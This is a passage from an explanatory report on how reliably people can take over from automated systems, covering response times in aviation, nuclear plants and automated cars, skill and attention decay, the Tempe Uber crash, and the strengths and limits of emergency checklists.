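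Preparation can shorten response times considerably. In an early simulator study of collision warnings, pilots took one to seven seconds to begin the manoeuvre. In a later study, pilots received a traffic alert 40 seconds before the instruction to climb or descend, and met several such instructions during the session. They responded in under two seconds on average. Neither figure would be a good estimate of the response time to a fault the pilot has never seen.

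The low-speed warning in the San Francisco crash came about 11 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was too late to be effective, according to NASA material prepared for an aviation working group. A crew that needed 8 to 11 seconds to begin responding would have left at most three seconds for the engines to build thrust and the aircraft to stop sinking.

For the Airbus that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB allowed the crew 35 seconds to recognise the bird strike and loss of thrust and decide what to do. In simulations, some pilots who turned back immediately after the bird strike reached a runway, but the one attempt made after a 35-second delay failed. Cardosi and colleagues point out that the 35-second figure was not based on cited data.

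Cardosi and colleagues consider it misguided to assign pilots a general error rate, because performance varies so much with the task, the training and the situation. They also treat simulator times as a best case. Both points seriously complicate any attempt to prove a 0.1% limit, but they are also reasons not to use four seconds for every failure. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from an aircraft manufacturers' association, would still let manufacturers start from standard times, but recommends validating them for the particular failure, with representative pilots and an allowance for surprise. A US law passed after the 737 MAX crashes also calls for realistic assumptions about response time.

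### Time margins in nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators compare the time available with the time a person needs to act, and ask for a margin between them. One important use of this comparison is for fires, which can damage the cables that operators need to control equipment from the main control room. Some plants therefore rely on someone going to a valve or breaker and operating it by hand. The NRC (2005) proposed adding acceptance criteria for these actions to its regulations. It later withdrew the proposal and instead published technical guidance, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852; Kolaczkowski, 2007).

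Under the guidance, an action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available. The plant has to consider whether they will have working instruments, a usable route, lighting, communications and any protective equipment they need. A crew then demonstrates the action at the plant. To be reliable, the action also needs enough spare time to cover slower crews, different fires and conditions that the demonstration cannot reproduce, such as thick smoke.

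A fire may burn for minutes before anyone knows about it. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, therefore estimates how long the plant's smoke detectors take to respond. It also includes photographs of the equipment that operators have to reach.

Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes the quantities that analysts use. The system time window runs from the reactor shutdown to the unwanted outcome. Analysts subtract the delay before the first cue and the time needed to carry out the action. What remains, *W*, is the time for noticing the problem and working out a response. In a method called HCR/ORE, the probability of responding too late is:

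P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(*W* / *T*½) / σ)

Here *T*½ is the time within which half of crews respond, σ describes how much crews differ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the system time window is 30 minutes, the first cue appears after 5 and the action takes another 5, so *W* is 20 minutes. Half of crews respond within 10 minutes, and σ is 0.4, so about one crew in six takes 15 minutes or more. The formula gives a 4% chance that a crew will respond too late.

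In this example, a typical crew needs 15 minutes and has 25 from the first cue, so the time margin is (25 − 15) / 15, or 67%. That is too small to meet Sherry and Bashatah's 0.1% limit, which would require about 14 more minutes of available time.

The choice of crew also affects the estimate. If the analyst timed one quick crew at 6.7 minutes and treated it as typical, the formula would give a 0.3% chance of being late instead of 4%. POGO, a US watchdog group, objected to the 2005 proposal partly for this reason. It wanted the NRC to withhold approval until all of a plant's operators had completed the actions in time. This would reduce the risk of relying on an unusually fast crew, but it would not make the demonstration more like a fire. POGO also criticised the lack of guidance on demonstration conditions.

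Analysts also use walkthroughs, training records and interviews to estimate the time required, and usually reduce the results to one number, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single number can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. The NRC has funded work with experts on estimating full distributions for the time required and the time available, for use in its IDHEAS-ECA method.

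A single software fault could disable several channels of a nuclear plant's digital protection system at once, so the plant has to show that some different means would still protect it. If the plant relies on operators for this, Appendix 18-A of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* calls for comparing the time available for them to act with the time they need. Engineers work out the time available by analysing the accident, and separately estimate the time needed, with an allowance for uncertainty.

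Crews then perform the actions in a simulator. Their average time should not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the planned margin should fit within the time available. NRC reviewers look more closely at actions with less than about 30 minutes to spare.

Response times measured with real crews are much better evidence than an assumed reaction time. There are never enough crews for the fact that they all responded in time to prove much, but how long they took is more informative. When 40 minutes are available, ten crews that need 8 to 12 minutes are far more reassuring than ten that need 30 to 39.

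### How long drivers need to take over

Some automated cars let the driver stop watching the road but still need the driver to take over in situations the car cannot handle. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* distinguishes takeovers that the car requests from those that drivers begin themselves. Many experiments study the first kind and measure time from the request, so their results do not include the time a driver would need to notice a failure that the car had not detected, as in Tempe.

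On average, drivers take over from an automated car quickly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. They were faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which is recent practice that a driver whose car asks for help for the first time in a year hasn't had.

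Average response times are difficult to apply to other situations because they depend on urgency. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 800 metres.

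A designer needs to know what share of drivers have still not responded when the time runs out. A survival function gives this share for any deadline, which an average response time cannot do. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Hassani Barbin and colleagues, 2026) includes survival functions in its comparison of ways to return control to the driver.

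Drivers also need time to steady the car after they take hold of the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues followed drivers' steering in a simulator after the automation switched off. The drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. A driver who has to swerve or merge soon after taking over may do it badly, although this does not mean that the drivers were about to crash for all of that time. A study that measures only the time until the driver touches the wheel will not capture this period of unsteady steering.

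Hurrying can also make the takeover worse. Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013). Drivers given the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally took over less well. The faster response times in urgent experiments may therefore overstate how well drivers cope with a short deadline.

Car designers can reduce the harm from slow responses by having the car stop itself. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires this when the driver does not respond to a request to take over, and normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop. A driver who needs 26 seconds would find the car slowing down or already stationary. Stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous, and the car must still be able to control itself until it has stopped. If a fault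 has disabled the steering or brakes, or the car has not recognised the danger, the driver may get much less than ten seconds.

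## How fast do unused skills and attention fade?

A person who has gone a year without having to take over may have lost some manual skill, such as steering smoothly, and some of the knowledge needed to work out what has gone wrong. They may also have stopped paying attention to a system that almost never fails.

Skills usually fade over weeks or months without use, while attention can lapse within minutes and return as soon as an alarm sounds. Practice can restore a forgotten skill, but it won't help a driver who is looking at a phone when the car fails.

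### How much skill people lose without practice

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, collected 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical experiment, people learned a task, took a test, stopped practising and took another test later. The reviewers measured the loss in standard deviations:

*d* = (mean score at the later test − mean score just after training) / standard deviation

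The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations. An average person who loses that much performs worse than about 83% of people did just after training.

Arthur and colleagues put the loss after more than a year at 1.4 standard deviations, which means the average participant performed worse than about 92% of people did when freshly trained. They wrote instead that the average participant performed at less than 92% of the earlier level, but a loss in standard deviations doesn't give the percentage of skill lost. The 1.4 figure is also uncertain, because their table of results gives 1.27 for the same period, from only three data points.

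Losses averaged 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.39 after three to six months, so they did not grow steadily with time. Each average comes from different tasks and people, so together they do not show how one person's skill fades.

The type of task made a clearer difference. The average loss was 1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 for physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. An operator who is out of practice may therefore respond almost as fast as before but make more mistakes, which a test of response time would miss.

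It is less clear whether skill at fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, fades faster than skill at continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. Earlier reviews concluded that it does. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but most of the cognitive tasks in their data were continuous, which may have distorted the comparison.

About 88% of those data points came from laboratories, and losses at work may be smaller. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from research relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38. For periods longer than a day, average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and again showed no clear linear relationship to time.

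A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), did find a steady relationship between time without practice and skill loss. It covered 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedural skills that involve movement, and treated that time as a continuous variable. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. On average, people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. If an override depends on accuracy, a person who practises it once a year could lose half the gain well before the next session.

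### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Flying offers evidence closer to a real override. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

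Airline pilots today have a different problem, because they fly often but leave most of the flying to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours each, in a simulator. Only two practised even sometimes without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

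The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. With both aids off, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds while arriving at the airport, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The 16 pilots did worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Fifteen tuned the equipment correctly, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. They could still operate the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

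The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and then made instruments fail. When they blocked the sensors that supply the airspeed indicators, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 still followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Only five increased thrust at the first stall warning, and half the pilots triggered it four or more times. The pilots noticed the fault but too often failed to understand it or respond correctly in time. Those who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instruments did no better.

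About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when they used the flight computer, and 5% when they navigated without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing.

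The correlations come from only 16 pilots, and they do not show that wandering thoughts caused the loss. The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Mengelkoch and colleagues did test their pilots before and after the break, and found the same difference between manual and cognitive skills. Together with the reviews, this is fairly good evidence that the ability to diagnose a fault fades before the ability to handle the controls, provided people learned the controls well.

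### Attention to automation that rarely fails

People can also miss a failure they would know how to handle. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, describes experiments in which people performed several flying tasks while automation handled another. People were poor at detecting the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, even after a catastrophic failure, but they monitored it well when its reliability varied. Training did not significantly change these effects.

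In other studies that Wood describes, pilots made errors 55% of the time when the automation gave incorrect information, although they had correct information to check it against. Neither teaching crews about this tendency nor reminding them on the display reduced the number of failures they missed. Nineteen of 20 experienced crews shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although there was no other sign of fire.

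Experience with unreliable automation may not protect people from complacency either. In one experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on a simulated process plant. The automation was completely reliable for some and worked only half the time for others. Researchers then tested them for two and a half hours with automation that was 100% or 60% reliable. People became complacent with the reliable system, and the kind of training made little difference. This suggests that attention depends more on how the current system has behaved than on earlier lessons about its faults, although a few hours in a laboratory can't reproduce years at work.

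More automation does not always make responses worse. Lanzilotta and Sheridan (2005), in *Human Factors Phase III*, trained 12 students for six hours on a high-speed train simulator. Each student then drove for three hours manually, three with partial automation such as cruise control, and three with full automation. They found no significant difference in how accurately the students responded to brake failures, motor failures and blocked crossings. Response times to brake and motor failures varied more with partial automation, perhaps because the students spent more time looking outside than at the instruments. But 12 students are too few to rule out a moderate effect. People who meet failures during a short experiment also have more reason to stay alert than a driver who meets one a year.

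Drivers can watch the road and still fail to react to a hazard if they expect the car to handle it. In one experiment, 76 drivers were given explicit instructions about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object they hit. Drivers may not realise that their attention has slipped. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than active drivers but overestimated their own awareness and readiness to respond.

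### Why better automation can cause more accidents

As automation improves, people need to take over less often, but accidents can still increase if they become much less attentive. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a test car can become harder to supervise safely as it improves.

Suppose a company improves its test car in three steps, with these invented results:

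| Car | Failures per 100,000 hours | Share the supervisor mishandles | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Improved | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Advanced | 20 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Mature | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |

The improved car fails a tenth as often as the early one but has twice as many accidents, because the supervisor is 20 times as likely to mishandle each failure. The advanced car fails a fiftieth as often as the early one but is still more dangerous. The mature car is the safest, although its supervisor is the least reliable.

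More generally, let *f* be the car's failure rate, and suppose the supervisor's failure probability is proportional to 1/*f*ᵃ. The accident rate is then proportional to *f*¹⁻ᵃ. If *a* is 0.5, making the car ten times as reliable cuts accidents by a factor of only about three. If *a* is 1, the accident rate stays the same, and if *a* is above 1, it rises. The rise has a limit, because the supervisor's failure probability cannot exceed 100%. Once the car fails rarely enough, it will be safer than the early car even if nobody is watching.

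In Koopman's account, a car that fails every few minutes keeps its supervisor alert, and the main difficulties are fatigue and responding correctly. The most dangerous period comes later, when failures still happen often enough to matter but too rarely to hold the supervisor's attention. A very mature car may be safe with a less attentive driver if it detects most of its own failures and gives enough warning. The curves behind this account are hypothetical, so they show how a dangerous middle period could arise but not when it would begin or end for a real car.

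A company that relaxes supervision because its car is improving could therefore do so at the worst time. Companies testing cars on public roads often have to report disengagements, when the automated driving stops and a person takes over, but these reports may not reveal the mistake. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, partly because the driver's ability to supervise also changes.

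For example, if a car needs 100 takeovers and its driver makes 99 of them, the company records 99 disengagements. If an improved car needs 80 and a less attentive driver makes only 64, recorded disengagements fall by about a third, but missed takeovers rise from 1 to 16.

### The Tempe test driver

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had cameras that recorded its operator, so NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes her attention in unusual detail. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for as long as 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the car later hit the pedestrian. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

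Lost skill does not explain the driver's late response. Investigators ruled out her experience, her knowledge of the system, fatigue and substance impairment as factors. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. As the car approached the pedestrian, it gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Visual Expert, a human factors website, criticises the Tempe police for judging the operator by data from ordinary drivers, since people supervising automation perform worse. The NTSB's estimate is also based on how drivers normally scan the road, so Uber could probably have expected no better from someone supervising a car for hours.

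The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to complacency and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

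It is hard to tell how much of the distraction came from trust in the car. The operator had put her phone in place before the drive, so her attention did not simply drift along the way. Uber banned phone use but did little to enforce the ban, and some drivers use phones in ordinary cars too.

Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, without driver input. When Uber resumed testing, it kept the Volvo system on, put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that alerted the operator at the wheel and a supervisor when that operator looked away for several seconds.

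### Skill loss among people who work with AI

Doctors who use AI to find abnormalities may also become worse at finding them without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

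The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the rate before the tool was introduced. Such tools are meant to increase detection, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. The later period also included more examinations, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been busier.

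The study also cannot separate lost skill from lost attention. The doctors still did almost half of their later examinations without AI, so they were still practising. They may have searched less carefully because they had become used to a tool that pointed out polyps. Researchers could distinguish the two by retesting the same doctors on the same recorded examinations after a period without the tool, to see whether their performance recovered.

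AI can also keep people from acquiring a skill, which Bainbridge feared would happen to later generations of plant operators. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. However, the engineers took the quiz soon after a single short task, so it measured how much they had learned, not how quickly they would forget it.

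## What can a written procedure do, and where does it fail?

People who rarely take over tend to forget steps, and lose track of which ones they have done, before they lose their feel for the controls. A written procedure can make up for some of this forgetting. It is a fixed list of steps for a named condition, which people read from a page or screen or memorise. A printed page doesn't change with disuse, but someone has to recognise when to open it, and whoever wrote it must have foreseen the situation.

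### The parts of a procedure

The bleed-and-feed procedure from the Halden experiment shows what a procedure needs. Operators must be able to recognise its trigger, a low water level in the steam generators. The steps must come in the right order, because an operator who opened the relief valves long before starting the pumps would drain water from the reactor without replacing it. After each step, the operator needs to check that it worked, for example by reading a flow meter. If a valve doesn't open, the operator needs an alternative, such as another valve or another procedure.

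Procedure writers can easily leave out how to check that a step worked. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) examined the emergency procedures at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. The instructions seldom described how the plant should respond to an action, so operators couldn't tell from them whether a step had worked. The names in the procedures often didn't match the labels on the panels, and it was unclear which procedures applied to which situations.

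A checklist can tell a flight crew in advance when to stop troubleshooting, by setting a limit on time or fuel. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), from the US government's Volpe transport research centre, reviewed five accidents and 20 incidents that pilots had reported to a US safety database. In nearly all 20 incidents the crew diverted or turned back, but they often spent time troubleshooting first and found it hard to decide when to stop.

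### Memory items and lists that crews read aloud

Pilots must take some actions before they have time to read a written procedure. *Checklist Memory Items* (2013), a study for the European aviation safety agency (EASA), defines a memory item as an action so urgent that consulting a checklist first could mean losing control of the aircraft, a crew member or a vital system. Pilots do these steps from memory, then take out the checklist. For the remaining steps, one pilot normally reads aloud while the other acts or confirms, which gives both a chance to catch a mistake.

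Memory items save time only if pilots remember them. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au tested 16 Boeing 737 pilots from a major US airline. The pilots thought the study was about new alerting systems, so they had no reason to revise. They sat in front of a poster of the flight deck while Au described the signs of five faults, none of which had its own warning light. The pilots had trouble identifying the faults and choosing the right checklist. They also added steps, left steps out and did steps in the wrong order. A poster lacks the sounds and movements that help pilots recognise a fault, so the study may exaggerate how hard diagnosis is. But the pilots were under little stress, and recall could be worse in a real emergency.

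Military pilots have used frequent repetition to retain memory items, the steps they must know by heart. In a US training system from the 1970s that Chandra and colleagues describe, pilots reviewed every memory item at least three times a month and took a test at least monthly. Those who failed could lose permission to fly. Au found that airline pilots study memory items only before a proficiency check, which usually comes every 6 or 12 months. Procedural skills fade quickly, so an airline pilot could forget a good deal between checks.

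Airlines can also give pilots less to remember. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority advises a maximum of six memory items and preferably no more than four. FAA guidance from 2017 is stricter. It recommends avoiding memory items where possible, allowing at most three, and including no conditional steps ("if this, then that"). A few years before that guidance, NASA researcher Barbara Burian counted the memory items at 11 operators and found totals from 1 to 87, according to Chandra and colleagues. One airline had ten for a runaway stabilizer alone. The checklist for that failure later mattered in the 737 MAX crashes.

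A short printed list can replace many memory items. In a 1997 simulator comparison, also in the Volpe review, crews with a quick reference checklist left out fewer steps than crews working from memory, and made fewer mistakes in the steps they did perform. They took longer, but instructors gave them higher ratings. If reading adds 20 seconds and the crew has three minutes, the printed list is the better choice. A pilot who has to abandon a take-off does not have 20 seconds, so the steps for doing that have to come from memory.

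### From causes to symptoms

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor without the operators realising. A misleading water level reading made them think the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About two and a half hours into the accident, the water no longer covered the core.

Malone and colleagues built a full-size mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions. They judged the procedures "grossly deficient" in helping operators diagnose the stuck valve or decide when to override the emergency pumps. They attributed the errors to the equipment, displays, procedures and training, not to any deficiency in the operators. With so many causes, it is hard to tell whether better procedures alone would have prevented the accident.

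Before the accident, operators had to identify the cause of a problem before they could choose a procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, points out that even a correct diagnosis did not help much when the prescribed equipment was out of order. *Training recommendations for ERG-based emergency operating procedures* says the procedures were also so wordy that the operator in charge might never open them. In December 1982 the NRC told every plant to submit documents for upgrading its emergency procedures, and in 1984 began auditing the results, according to the NRC's *Inspection Procedure for Upgraded Emergency Operating Procedures*.

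Many of the new procedures start from symptoms. If the pressure in a reactor is falling, the cause could be a broken pipe, a stuck relief valve, a broken steam line or some combination of these. An operator who has to name the cause first may mistakenly blame the steam line, isolate it, and leave water escaping through the stuck valve. Under a symptom-based procedure, the operator checks whether the coolant is close to boiling at its current pressure and, if it is, keeps the emergency pumps running, whatever the cause. At Three Mile Island, operators following that rule would have kept the pumps on even though nobody knew about the stuck valve.

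This approach also works better when several faults occur together. Ten possible faults can form 45 different pairs and 120 groups of three, more than anyone could write procedures for or teach. A reactor needs only a few conditions to stay safe, such as enough water over the core and a way to remove heat, and these stay the same however many faults there are.

Some of the new procedures also use two columns. The left gives each step and the expected response, and the right gives the action to take if that response does not appear. An operator who finds that a pump has not started can look across the page for an alternative.

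*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report from the early 1980s, concluded that the new symptom-based approach could work in theory, but warned that operators may respond ineffectively because different accidents can produce similar symptoms. For example, operators need to add water when a leak lowers the pressure, but after a steam line break, too much cold water at high pressure can strain the reactor vessel. The report proposed mapping out possible accident sequences in advance and checking that the guidance leads to the right response at each point where an operator must act.

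A symptom-based procedure also depends on instruments that show the symptom. The Halden crews had such a procedure, but most started bleed and feed too late when stuck sensors hid the low water level.

### Crisis checklists in the operating room

Surgery provides a more direct test of written procedures, because researchers have compared the same teams with and without them. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial published in 2013. Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals faced simulated crises such as cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and a violent allergic reaction. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of the scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Three physicians watched the recordings and scored the teams on 47 critical steps.

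Every team did better with the checklists. Overall, the teams missed 6% of the steps with the checklists and 23% without them. After adjusting for the hospital, the scenario and any learning or tiredness during the day, the checklists cut the risk of missing a step to an estimated 0.28 of what it was without them (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

The difference grows when an emergency requires several steps. If a crisis has seven critical steps and misses are independent, a team will complete all seven 65% of the time with the checklists (0.94⁷) and 16% without them (0.77⁷). These figures are rough because real misses probably cluster in the hardest cases.

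The trial measured whether teams took the recommended steps, not whether patients survived. Few surgeons took part. The checklists were already at the anaesthesia machine and the nurse's work area, and people who spend a day in a simulator expect something to go wrong. No one had to notice that an automated system had failed and take over from it, so the 6% is not an estimate of how often a human override fails.

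The trial also provides little evidence about unfamiliar problems. Most of the checklists were for a specific emergency. Two were for unexplained drops in blood pressure or oxygen, and one scenario began with such a drop, but the researchers pooled its results with those of a bleeding scenario.

Some participants started using a checklist but put it down in the middle of the crisis. Others were unsure who should read it aloud, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when they ran out of ideas. Gawande and colleagues concluded that hospitals would need to train teams to use the checklists, because simply putting them in operating rooms might not help patients.

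### Where procedures break down

In most of the 20 incidents that Chandra and colleagues studied, the flight crew found the right checklist and followed it. But crews had trouble diagnosing the fault in about half of the incidents, and in a few the checklist did not cover the problem. In nearly all 20 incidents, the crew could not fix the fault in flight, so the procedure mainly helped them keep the aircraft safe until they landed.

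An earlier review, Burian and Barshi's *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, had less encouraging results. It examined 107 reports from the same database and found that many complications arose from the checklists and other materials crews were using. According to the Volpe review, crews handled only 25 of the 107 situations well. Neither set of reports shows how often checklists fail, because pilots choose what to report and researchers chose which reports to study.

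Sometimes no procedure matches the fault. One Boeing 737 crew saw the steering guidance on the captain's display come and go. Then the autothrottle increased one engine's power by itself, and a low fuel pressure light came on although there were 22,000 pounds of fuel on board. The crew found nothing in their handbook that covered this combination, and the airline's maintenance staff had no clear solution either. The pilots turned back and landed.

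The crew of Qantas flight 72 had even less guidance in 2008, when false sensor readings and a software flaw made their Airbus A330 pitch down twice, seriously injuring 12 people. The captain never found the cause. He flew by hand, using the first officer's instruments and the standby display, and diverted. Because modern aircraft systems are so closely connected, manufacturers cannot easily test every combination of failures, and some faults will always lack a checklist. An FAA and industry working group recommended in 2013 that pilots get general strategies for such cases.

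Having too many procedures can be as difficult as having none. In 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart and damaged many other systems. The aircraft's computer listed the faults with actions for each, and the crew spent 50 minutes working through the list while new messages kept appearing. They began to doubt the instructions. They had time to work through them because the aircraft could still fly, and they landed safely 1 hour and 50 minutes after the engine failed. If they had had only ten minutes, they would have had to decide which checklists to skip. According to *Overview of the Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project* (Burian, Dismukes and Barshi, 2003), aviation emergency procedures generally deal with aircraft systems and not with the situation as a whole, so a crew with several faults has to set the priorities itself.

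A procedure can also do harm if it rests on a wrong assumption about the state of the system. The pipeline operators in Edmonton followed a procedure for a gap in the flow and pumped more oil out of a broken pipe. In one of the Volpe incidents, a crew noticed that one side of the aircraft held less fuel than the other. They followed the checklist for each warning but refused to open the cross-feeds, which connect the two sides, because they worried about losing more fuel. Balancing the tanks makes sense if the fuel is merely uneven, but if one side is leaking, it can send more fuel into the leak.

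Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), researchers at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, studied this kind of problem in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*. They put 20 working Airbus A330 pilots, in crews of two, through a simulated Atlantic crossing. One of the two fuel computers was out of service before the flight, and the automatic fuel management then failed. The aircraft was also leaking fuel at 1.5 kg a second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. The crews had to find the leak themselves, and the session ended when they announced where they would divert.

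The researchers calculated that the best crew would have landed with about 4,470 kg of fuel, two others would have landed with about 500 kg or less, and the worst would have run out, 500 kg short of what it needed. The crews lost 41% to 94% of the fuel exposed to the leak and flew 6% to 49% farther than the shortest possible route. All the pilots had the same qualification for the aircraft.

Some crews showed what Mohrmann and colleagues call "checklist bias", assuming that the procedures would explain and solve the problem. This bias was more common among pilots with less experience on the A330. Each checklist changed the fuel system's settings, which made the leak harder to recognise. Better crews read a checklist through before starting it, knew its limits and checked the effect of each step against other information. Distrusting procedures, making repeated resets and blaming the computer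 for everything also went with poor results, so the useful skill seems to be knowing what a checklist assumes.

The experiment had ten crews and no comparison group, so it can't show how much each habit mattered. The researchers ranked the crews by performance and inferred causes from differences in what crews ranked next to each other did, but some of those differences may have been coincidences. The spread in remaining fuel is firmer evidence, though it depends partly on projecting each crew's plan forward to landing.

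Crews can also make a wrong assumption when they choose a branch within a checklist. During an in-flight fire that Burian studied, the crew correctly completed the memory items on the first checklist. Someone then chose the branch for "descent not required" without consulting the captain, so the crew did not prepare to release the cabin pressure, which delayed the evacuation after landing. They had 18 minutes to prepare, but they did some of the later steps from memory and never opened the checklists for an emergency descent or an evacuation.

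Finally, conditions may make a step impossible. The crew of the Airbus that ditched in the Hudson began a checklist for losing both engines that was written for much higher altitudes. They had lost thrust at about 2,800 feet and could not finish the checklist. In another of the Volpe incidents, the displayed instructions were to adjust the trim by hand, but the trim wheel was frozen. The pilots flew by hand constantly to keep the aircraft steady, and diverted.

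Checklist developers often misjudge how and when crews will use their checklists. *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian) compared developers' expectations with interviews, simulator observations and the checklists themselves, and found that many did not match real emergencies. *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* (Burian, 2006) notes that developers have little research to guide them and rely on system requirements, past practice and their own judgement. Testing a checklist with ordinary crews, in the shortest time they might have and with some equipment broken, would expose many of these mistakes before a real emergency.

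### When a procedure can be enough

How much a procedure helps depends on how many demands it covers. Suppose it covers 90% of them and reduces the failure rate in those cases from 20% to 5%, while people fail half the time in the other 10%. The overall failure probability falls from 23% to 9.5%, and more than half of the remaining failures come from the uncovered cases. Coverage could be lower if automation fails mostly in situations that nobody foresaw. If the same procedure covered only half of the demands, the overall failure probability would be 27.5%.

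A written procedure alone is most likely to be enough when there is a single fault that has clear, reliable signs and doesn't disable the instruments that reveal it. The right action should be the same for every likely cause, or do little harm if the person has misread the situation. People need time to read the steps, or the steps must be few enough to rehearse every month. Someone should have already carried them out on the real equipment, in conditions as bad as the emergency might bring. People also need to be able to see whether each step has worked, and have an alternative if it hasn't.

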